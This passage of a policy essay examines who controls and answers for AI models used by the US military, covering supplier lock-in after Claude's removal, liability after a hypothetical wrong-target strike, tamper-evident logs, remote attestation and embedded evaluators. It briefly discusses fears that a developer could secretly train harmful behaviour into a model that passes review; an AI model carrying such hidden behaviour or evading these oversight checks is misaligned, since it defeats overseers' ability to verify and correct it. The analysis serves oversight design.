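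Some contractors were much less dependent. Lockheed Martin told Fortune that it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work relied on a single supplier of language models. Lockheed had reason to reassure the Pentagon, but its claim is plausible because it had designed its software to work with several models. Lock-in depends partly on choices a customer makes before any dispute begins.

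How hard it is to switch suppliers depends on which one the customer wants to leave. When a contractor moved from Claude to another model on Amazon's cloud, it replaced the developer and kept the cloud provider. Palantir likewise remained the integrator for Maven after the Pentagon replaced Claude there. Moving the data, access controls and security approvals to a different cloud would probably take much longer than changing the model. The Pentagon has shown that it can replace a developer in about seven months, but not that it could replace Amazon or Palantir as quickly.

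Contractors worry that they may have to replace a model they want to keep. In November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that those relying on Claude for federal work would face legal and practical risks unless Anthropic won its challenge. The possibility of losing a model gives contractors a reason to pay for a second one, even if the first works well.

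### Does competition make suppliers more careful?

If customers can judge quality and easily change suppliers, a company that cuts corners loses business. In Hart and colleagues' model, such perfect competition gives a private supplier exactly the right incentives. But they doubt it would work as well for hospitals as for schools, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has left out care to save money.

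Competition probably does more to improve speed and price than security that customers can't inspect. Agencies buying AI notice a slow model or a bad summary, and Michael said that Maven's users preferred some of the replacements to Claude. They are much less likely to notice that a provider has kept an old signing key or hired escorts who can't read code. Years before the 2023 intrusion, Google and Amazon had built stronger defences against forged tokens than Microsoft had, yet many agencies stayed with Microsoft.

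Competition can also reward the supplier with the fewest limits. OpenAI accepted the any-lawful-use term the day Anthropic lost its place, and Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the Nimbus contract partly by accepting Israel's terms. Hart and colleagues describe the same danger in prisons. If judges chose where to send each convict, some might prefer harsh prisons and others soft ones, and contractors would give the judges what they wanted even if that harmed society.

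Whether this is harmful depends on what the limits are for. The Pentagon has its own reasons to avoid hitting the wrong target, so it may still pay for a model that its developer has tested thoroughly. It has less reason to pay for limits that protect people under surveillance, who aren't customers of its suppliers and may never learn that anyone used AI to watch them. Once the Pentagon demands the same contract term from every developer, none can win its business by offering stricter limits.

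However, a developer can keep more of its limits if it sells something nobody else does. In April 2026, about six weeks after the designation, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using the model around that time.

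## Who answers when a jointly run system fails

Suppose an officer at a military headquarters asks a model on a classified network which of three trucks belongs to a militia commander. The model picks the wrong truck, the officer orders a strike, and a family dies. Investigators then find that the agency had not updated its record of the commander's vehicles and that the integrator's search software had left out the date of that record. They also find that the developer knew the model sounded too certain when records conflicted, and that the cloud provider had been slow to install a newer version that did so less often.

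The example is invented, but militaries already use models for similar work. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Anthropic's model in bombing Iran, including for "target identification". On the first day of that war, an American airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part, he said he didn't know, and nobody has shown publicly that they did.

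### What each party would have to report

| Party | What it would probably know | Whom it would have to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The question, the answer, the order and the deaths | Its own chain of command, and Congress if a reporting law applies or a committee demands it |
| Integrator | How its software chose the records | The Pentagon, as far as its contract requires |
| Cloud provider | Which version ran and whether the machines worked normally | The Pentagon, if someone had broken into the system; otherwise as its contract requires |
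| Developer | The model's known weaknesses, but perhaps not that the strike took place | Whoever bought the model, as far as the contract requires |

Pentagon contracts commonly require companies to report break-ins quickly. A wrong answer from a model that hasn't been hacked isn't a break-in, so the companies' duties would depend on the terms they had negotiated. As a rule, none of the four would have to tell the family's relatives how the mistake happened.

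The developer might have had to tell the Pentagon about its model's risks before the strike. The Intercept found that under the prototype contracts of July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and to forecast the dangers of new ones. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that this lets companies judge the risks of their own products. The forecasts would still be useful to an agency that tested them, because the developer often learns of a weakness first.

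### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person had helped cause the result and acted voluntarily.

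*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) shows how far those questions can be pursued. It helps to describe the failure narrowly. Nobody at the developer ordered the strike, but somebody there may have decided not to warn customers that the model can present wrong answers as certain. Ignorance is a weak excuse when a fault is so common that any competent official should expect it. Although the officer couldn't have foreseen this particular error, he should have known that models make errors and checked the answer.

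In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) replied that philosophers who find a shortage of individual responsibility in such cases are "too quick". They have a point about the trucks, since we can probably identify who made each mistake. But Thompson also noticed that the harm can be far greater than any individual's wrongdoing. The engineer who left a date out of a search result was careless, but it would be odd to treat him as a killer.

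Thompson proposed that people should also be responsible for the design of an organisation. After a failure, an independent inquiry would separate individual errors from faults in the structure. Particular people would then be assigned to monitor and correct the structure. If the same fault caused another disaster, they would answer for leaving it in place, even if many others had contributed.

He criticised the 9/11 Commission for declining to blame individuals. It wrote that information "was not shared" but did not name who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell whose job needed to change.

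In the truck example, one official could be responsible for checking the whole path from the vehicle record to the model's answer. That seems more useful than dividing the blame for the deaths among dozens of people. It would be harder to arrange among four organisations than inside one, because a Pentagon official can't reorganise a developer's testing. Thompson says overseers need independence and information; an official with neither would mainly be a convenient person to blame.

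### Inspectors general and Congress

The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste and misconduct across the department. The Inspector General Act lets that office subpoena private companies' records, so it could obtain the developer's test results even if the developer had no direct contract with the Pentagon. It could recommend changes but couldn't fine the developer or compensate the family's relatives.

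The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, but must tell Congress why. The president can also dismiss an inspector general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's at the start of his second term. And an inspector general may simply pass a problem on, as DISA's did with the complaint about Microsoft's digital escorts.

Congress receives information directly from the Pentagon about its most secret work. In a special access programme, the Pentagon limits knowledge of a project to approved people, even among those with the right clearance. Section 119 of title 10 of the US Code requires the Pentagon to report on these programmes every year to the committees that oversee defence and its budget, and to notify them before it starts a new one. The defence secretary can waive the full report for an especially sensitive programme, in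 which case only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee receive the information.

The system that chose the truck might never appear in these reports, because using a classified network doesn't make it a special access programme, and the reports cover a programme's purpose, cost and progress rather than each mistake. If a committee learned about the strike, it could hold a closed hearing and subpoena the developer's executives. Such a hearing is one of the few ways to question all four parties about the same event.

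### Suing the company that built it

The relatives would have little chance of suing the US government, because the law that allows suits over federal negligence excludes claims arising from combat. They might try to sue the companies.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) gave military suppliers a defence against some of these suits. David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived a helicopter crash off Virginia but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, since it opened outwards against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000, and an appeals court took the award away. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court decided that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

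- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment matched them; and
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The majority reasoned that if suppliers had to pay for the government's design choices, they would refuse the work or raise their prices. But it thought the defence would not normally cover a standard helicopter that an official ordered by model number, because the government would not have chosen the hatch's design.

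A general-purpose AI model is much closer to the standard helicopter. The Pentagon doesn't specify how a model should weigh conflicting records, so the developer probably wouldn't meet the first condition. The integrator might meet it if officials had approved a detailed design for the search software. The developer would also lose the defence if it hid the model's false certainty, which gives it a reason to disclose such faults.

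The defence could matter more if the Pentagon had asked for a model that seldom refuses. Biddle found that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. If the Pentagon had ordered a model without that refusal, and the model then chose the truck, the developer could argue that the government had wanted the feature that caused the harm. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that their final contract called for "minimal refusal rates".

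In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), decided in April, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend the defence to contractors who depart from their instructions. The case arose from a 2016 attack at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. The military knew of his past with the Taliban but had cleared him for the job because it wanted contractors to hire Afghans. Fluor was supposed to supervise him, but the Army found that Fluor's supervisors poorly understood which of them was responsible for him.

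Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the bomb, sued Fluor. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that his suit could continue, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the lax supervision he alleged. The Court did not decide whether Fluor was liable.

The relatives in the truck example could argue that nobody had told the integrator to leave out the date. The companies would answer that an officer chose to strike, and the ruling could still protect decisions that are really the military's own. If the relatives were foreign, the court might also have to decide which country's law applied.

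Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that Fluor would try to blame the military and might demand sensitive documents or question commanders. Every company in the truck example would have the same incentive. He was right that a jury can hardly divide blame fairly without examining the military's part. But immunity for everything a contractor does in a war zone would also protect careless acts that the military had forbidden. Congress could still grant wider protection by statute, as it has for contractors in atomic weapons tests. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that military contractors will reconsider their risks and prices.

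### When the evidence is secret

*The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022), a report for Congress, explains that the government can keep evidence out of a civil case if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. The head of the department concerned must consider the matter personally and claim the privilege in writing. Once a court accepts the claim, the evidence is excluded no matter how much a party needs it. Some courts then dismiss the whole case, while others continue without it.

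The government can step into a suit between private parties to claim the privilege. By 2011 it had done so in a significant number of cases against contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company can neither claim nor waive the privilege. In the truck example, the government could therefore withhold the log of the officer's question from the relatives, and the developer couldn't release the log to defend itself.

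The leading case began with a plane crash that killed three civilians during a test of secret electronic equipment. Their widows sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal, largely on the Air Force's word. Decades later, the daughter of one of the men found the declassified report online. The families said it contained nothing about secret equipment, but the courts would not reopen the case. A judge thought the report might still have revealed something about Air Force engineering.

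### Contract penalties

The Pentagon could refuse to pay for the faulty system, demand repairs, end the contract or exclude the supplier from future work. These penalties mostly affect the company that signed the contract. If the developer had supplied its model through the integrator, the Pentagon would usually have to claim against the integrator, which could then claim against the developer. The relatives would receive none of the money from these claims.

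A penalty also requires a breach, and a developer that never guaranteed a level of accuracy hasn't necessarily committed one when its model picks the wrong truck. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI's agreement for ambiguous wording, which can protect either side from having to answer for a violation. It noted that the Pentagon had reportedly offered to respect Anthropic's limits only "as appropriate".

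If a company knowingly lied to get paid, for example by inventing test results, the government could sue under the False Claims Act for several times its loss. The Act doesn't punish honest mistakes. It can apply to a developer working through an integrator, and a whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf.

Secrecy can also defeat the government's own claims. Elsea and Liu describe a contract dispute between the government and General Dynamics in which the company had a plausible defence that it couldn't present without revealing stealth technology. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to help either side. If a dispute over the truck ended the same way, whoever held the money at the time would keep it.

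### The suits to obtain the contracts

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies. It doesn't apply to companies, and agencies may withhold classified information and trade secrets. In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had published only snippets of its Pentagon contract and would not answer questions about the rest. The Intercept later sued the Pentagon to obtain the AI contracts, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

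By September the suit had produced more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted. They include the July 2025 prototype contracts and some later amendments, but only OpenAI's documents cover work on classified networks.

The released papers don't settle the dispute over refusals. In the amendment for classified networks, the government blacked out all the text under one heading. In the earlier document, the text under that heading included a request for "minimal refusal rates". The government's lawyer promised a correct version of the earlier document but gave no date.

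Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026) announced a separate suit, on behalf of the non-profit news organisation The War Horse, for records of how senior military officials use generative AI. Those records could show more about how the AI is actually used than a contract does. For the truck, the relatives would need the log itself, which would almost certainly be classified.

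### Who found the failures and who paid

| Case | Who found the problem | Who was told | Who paid | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA's failures in 1963 | The CIA and the Air Force, which disagreed about the remedy | Senior officials, in secret | Taxpayers | A new division of authority in 1965 and shared telemetry in 1966 |
| The waste drum from Los Alamos, 2014 | Government investigators, after it burst | The public | Mostly taxpayers; the operator lost about $57 million in fees | A new operator in 2018 |
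| The intrusion into Microsoft's email service, 2023 | The State Department | Microsoft, then other victims and the public | The victims lost private emails; Microsoft had to repair its systems | Free security logs and new signing keys |
| Microsoft's digital escorts, 2025 | A former contractor, then journalists | A Pentagon hotline and Congress, then the public | Microsoft received a letter of concern; no fine is publicly known | A ban on staff from four countries and a rule that escorts must be qualified |
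| Unit 8200's archive on Microsoft's cloud, 2025 | Journalists with leaked documents | The public and Microsoft's headquarters | The unit lost some services; several Microsoft managers in Israel reportedly left | Closer reviews of military contracts |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The Pentagon alleged a risk but showed no technical failure | Anthropic and Congress, after the decision | Anthropic lost business; the Pentagon and its contractors had to replace Claude | The Pentagon moved to other models |
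| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Critics found gaps in the wording; no failure is publicly known | The public, from published extracts | Nobody, as far as is known | New wording on surveillance |
| The flaw in Claude Fable 5's filters, 2026 | Amazon | Anthropic, then the White House | Customers lost access for almost 19 days | A new filter and earlier government testing |

Outsiders found several of these problems because they had their own logs, inside sources or direct access to the model. After a strike on the wrong truck, the victims' relatives would have none of these. Journalists would need a leak, and an independent researcher couldn't test the model on the classified network. The officer's own unit might be the only group that knew the model's answer was wrong, and it would have good reason to keep quiet.

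## Designs for sharing control

The officer's unit would find it harder to hide the model's wrong answer if someone outside the unit had to approve the strike or kept a record that the unit couldn't change. Most designs for sharing control try to provide one of these checks. Others change who owns the model or who may inspect the company that trained it.

### Two keys for the Thor missiles

Britain and the United States tried joint approval for nuclear missiles under a February 1958 agreement, published in the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1958). The United States supplied Thor missiles, which Britain owned and operated. The warheads stayed in "full United States ownership, custody and control", and both governments had to agree to a launch. By April 1960, there were 60 missiles at bases in England.

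In the launch procedure described in *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), a Royal Air Force officer's key started the launch sequence and a US Air Force officer's key armed the warhead. The officers received their orders through separate chains of command, so neither government was supposed to be able to launch an armed missile alone. An American detachment looked after the warheads and received the orders to release them, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

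The planners first intended to store the warheads apart from the missiles, but preparing a missile would then have taken 24 to 57 hours. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the governments decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, which cut the preparation time to 15 minutes. American custody then depended largely on one officer's key. The US secretary of state was warned that Britain also had a key and could claim custody by the same reasoning.

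The keys had technical faults too. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and American engineers had to correct the problem on every missile. Another RAF officer recalled that looking for ways around the two keys was "a game we all played". The agreement gave the two governments equal vetoes, but Twigge and Scott think British crews might have managed to arm a missile without American consent. They consider it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because the British outnumbered the one American who took part in each launch.

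The keys also controlled only the launch, not the preparations for it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, who commanded the RAF's bombers and missiles, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. American officers in Britain would have known, but historians have found no record that senior officials in Washington did. Cross acted within his authority, and about two-thirds of the missiles were normally on standby. But that same week, American leaders took the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign that Moscow meant to fire them.

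The British key to the Thor missiles also could not stop the United States from starting a war elsewhere. British commanders expected the US government to tell them before it attacked Cuba, but thought this might be "information rather than consultation". The Soviet Union could have struck Britain in retaliation even if no Thor had been launched.

Joint approval of an AI system's actions could leave similar gaps. If an agency and a developer must both approve before a model attacks a foreign computer network, the agency might still decide alone to give the model the attack tools and a list of targets. The developer would then approve only the last step, under pressure and with little time.

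### How many approvals?

Suppose the agency, the developer and the cloud provider each review requests for dangerous actions, such as switching off a filter. As in the earlier example of three parties with vetoes, each is independently wrong 10% of the time. Requiring all three to approve lets through 0.1% of harmful requests but blocks 27.1% of legitimate ones. Requiring only two approvals lets through 2.8% of harmful requests and blocks 2.8% of legitimate ones, since (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

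Real reviewers may all read the same false intelligence report or fear the same president. Suppose each reviewer is still wrong 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from a shared cause that makes all three wrong at once. This happens in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each is wrong independently about 5.3% of the time.

| Rule | Wrongful approvals, independent errors | Wrongful refusals, independent errors | Wrongful approvals, half of errors shared | Wrongful refusals, half of errors shared |
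|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party decides | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |

When reviewers share errors, requiring unanimity lets through about 50 times as many harmful requests as before, even though no reviewer has become less accurate. Unanimity is then only slightly better than the two-of-three rule.

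Whether unanimity is better than the two-of-three rule depends on how much worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful. If errors are independent, a wrongful approval has to be about 900 times as bad as a wrongful refusal before unanimity is better. If half of the errors are shared, it has to be about 1,800 times as bad. Launching a nuclear missile by mistake is easily that bad, but few of the things an agency does with a language model would be.

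Adding a reviewer with different information and a different employer therefore helps more than adding one who reads the same briefing. A developer has different information, but without clearances and an explanation of the mission, it would probably be wrong more than 10% of the time.

Joint approval would give the developer a say in which uses are permitted, and perhaps in shutting the system off. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's two limits partly because it thought the company wanted such a role in operations. It has a stronger case against a company's veto than against an ally's, because Britain's government answered to British voters, while a company's managers answer to its owners. An agency could avoid this problem by requiring the second approval to come from another public body, such as a separate command or an inspector general's office.

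### A log that nobody can quietly change

A shared log would let the parties prove afterwards what had happened, but it wouldn't give the developer a veto. It relies on a hash, a calculation that turns any record into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the record produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically reconstruct the record from its fingerprint.

Each new entry in the agency's log of prompts includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. Every hour, the agency sends the latest fingerprint to the developer and the cloud provider, which keep it. The companies can't read the prompts, but an inspector with a clearance could later recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with the companies'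 copies to check whether the agency had rewritten the log.

The system should add a secret random number to each entry before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could guess a short prompt and check whether its fingerprint matched. The fingerprints would also have to leave the classified network through an approved transfer. Sending them on a fixed schedule would avoid revealing when the agency was busy.

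After a mistaken strike like the one on the truck, a log of this kind could show that nobody had rewritten the officer's question or the model's answer. But it wouldn't reveal a prompt the system never recorded, and the government could still refuse to show the log to a court. It affects only one of the six kinds of control, who sees prompts and logs, and there it gives the companies evidence of tampering but doesn't let them read anything.

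The software could help prevent missing entries by answering each question only after recording it. The companies would then need proof that the agency was running that software and not a modified copy.

### Proof of which model is running

Some processors can supply this proof through remote attestation. The chip's maker builds a secret key into the processor. When the machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which can include the model's weights. Anyone checking the machine sends it a random number, and the processor uses its key to sign the number and the fingerprint together. The random number prevents the machine's operator from reusing an old signed fingerprint. The checker then compares the fingerprint with the fingerprint of the version everyone approved.

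Confidential computing combines this check with encrypted memory. The developer delivers encrypted weights and releases the key only to a machine that has passed the check. The cloud provider's administrators can keep the machine running but can't read the weights or the prompts, even while the model is working. A provider could therefore hold a copy of the weights without being able to use it freely.

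For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 specialists and officials about the most important work in AI security. Participants ranked confidential computing fourth, methods for auditing AI companies and systems seventh, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth. Some of the researchers disclosed that they work for companies that could profit from these recommendations, and independent reviewers checked for bias. The rankings show which work participants considered important, but not whether the technology is ready for a classified network.

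OpenAI says it controls the filters around its model under its agreement with the Pentagon. With attestation, a signed report could show that the approved filters were still in place. Attestation would not help with the government's fear that Anthropic might secretly train harmful behaviour into a future version of Claude, because if the Pentagon tested and approved such a version without noticing the problem, its fingerprint would still match the approved one.

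The main objection is that everybody has to trust the chip's maker. A skilled attacker with physical access to the machine may also be able to extract the key, and on a classified network the customer or its host has that access. Proof of which model is running doesn't show whether the agency is using it lawfully.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a simpler check for finding secret training runs. An auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating.

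### RAND's five security levels

A thief who copies the weights escapes all of these controls. RAND, a US research organisation, has defined five security levels for weights, based on the attackers each should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
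| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached SL3. Their security may have improved since then. He expected companies to need advice and support from intelligence agencies at the highest security levels.

A company can buy better locks and hire more guards, but it can't easily find out which of its engineers a foreign intelligence service has approached, whereas a government may know. Gekker and colleagues list several other ways a government could help, such as vetting staff and paying for protection that a company couldn't justify to its shareholders. The whole country would benefit if a developer spent enough to stop a major state's best hackers, but the developer might gain few extra customers.

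The objection to having a government help protect a model is that the government gains power over it. Officials who vet the staff can influence whom the developer hires, and officials who design the secure storage for the weights will know how to get into it. RAND's security levels measure protection against theft, so a model could be at SL5 and still be controlled by a government that misused it. A developer that accepted this help would need an agreement stating that guarding the weights gives the government no right to run them.

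### Who should own the model?

Other proposals change the organisation around the model. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments use cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries. The providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify customers' identities and enforce the rules. Belfield prefers a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies train the most advanced models together.

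| Form | Main change in control | Supporter or precedent | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-private partnership | Governments and companies jointly hold the weights and approve new versions | Belfield; the 1965 agreement on US spy satellites is a loose precedent | It may become the only project, with nobody outside it able to check it |
| Government-run project | The government holds the weights and can set all the rules | The government-owned nuclear weapons laboratories, though contractors run them | One government has all six kinds of control |
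| Several competing suppliers | The agency can replace any one developer | Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who called relying on one model a mistake | More companies have weights to steal, and they may compete by dropping limits |
| Cloud providers as intermediaries | The provider checks customers and can cut them off | Heim and colleagues | The provider often can't see what a customer is doing and may profit from it |

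Belfield expects that, if the trend of the past decade continues, training the largest model in 2030 could use about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and require total investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and states could afford that. He thinks a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a big technology company or a single state. Access to advanced chips would give countries and companies a reason to join. He acknowledges that the case for a joint project would be much weaker if computing power stopped driving progress or if developers could train large models across many small sites.

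His plan begins with a pilot and later absorbs the remaining projects. Those projects are useful to people who disagree with the central one. In 2026 Anthropic could refuse two uses of Claude, and the Pentagon could buy other models. Engineers who objected to one company's decisions could work for another, and outsiders could compare the companies' models. In a single project, whoever controlled its leadership would decide who could use the most capable model and for what. If they wanted to use it against political opponents, nobody else would have an equally capable system to detect or resist this.

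A supporter could reply that control is already concentrated, since only a few companies can train such models and their managers are unelected. One site would also be easier to protect than five. Allied governments with a real share of the project could refuse an abuse that a single company's board might allow.

That reply depends on how much power the allies would have in practice. If the computers and most of the staff were in the United States, the Americans might be able to ignore a British veto. With Thor, British crews could perhaps have got around the one American officer, but in an American data centre the Americans would outnumber the British. The allies would need to hold something the project couldn't run without, such as a share of the key that decrypts the weights.

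Using competing suppliers avoids this concentration, but it doesn't protect the public from misuse if every contract allows any lawful use. The Pentagon's eight agreements make it less dependent on any single company and also make each company's refusal less effective.

Cloud providers are well placed to enforce rules, because there are few of them and they already measure what customers use. When Anthropic withdrew Fable in June 2026, Amazon's cloud business could end access for every customer on its platform that evening. But a provider may not know what its customers store, and it may have a conflict of interest. Microsoft stored Unit 8200's recordings for years without establishing what they were, and Amazon has invested billions in a developer whose models it sells. Classified networks would be the hardest for a provider to police, because it would have to report a government customer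 that also makes the rules.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Another proposal is to place independent specialists inside the developer. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A developer may use a model internally long before selling it, and the danger depends on the company's own monitoring as well as on the model. Testers who see only the finished product learn little about the internal use or the monitoring. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

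In September 2026 Anthropic committed to this kind of evaluation. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. On 15 October Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models.

METR's team has six members, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). They have Anthropic computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's risk assessors use. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, and METR may then say publicly whether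 it thinks the removal was justified.

METR has the highest of three levels of access. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission.

Anthropic compares METR's access to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. He said big banks have large teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He still thought the access was a real step and called it a pilot. Bank examiners also have legal authority,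 whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

For government work, the ban on seeing customers' data matters more than the size of the team. METR can examine how Anthropic trains and tests a model, and might notice if the company secretly trained it to behave harmfully, but METR can't see what a military customer asks the model to do. Anthropic couldn't grant that access for Claude Gov because it can't see those prompts itself.

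An evaluator who checks both a developer's model and an agency's use of it would need a security clearance and permission from the agency and the developer. The agency might agree to let cleared evaluators read a random sample of the logs and report to an inspector general or a congressional committee. Someone outside the chain of command could then see the prompts without gaining power over operations. But an agency that grants clearances can also withdraw them from an evaluator it dislikes, so somebody else should appoint and pay the evaluators.

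### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name that Trump prefers for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

- technical controls that monitor a model during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems;
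- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass very different audits.

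The accord also covers only part of a shared system. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, which host or integrate models for the government, did not sign it. All four layers are inside the developer or report to it, so none of them would examine how an agency uses a model after delivery.

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its leader. Another of its four leaders is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026), so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

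The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set deadlines, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date. Anthropic had brought in METR before the meeting, but METR's access came from a commitment Anthropic made before signing the accord.
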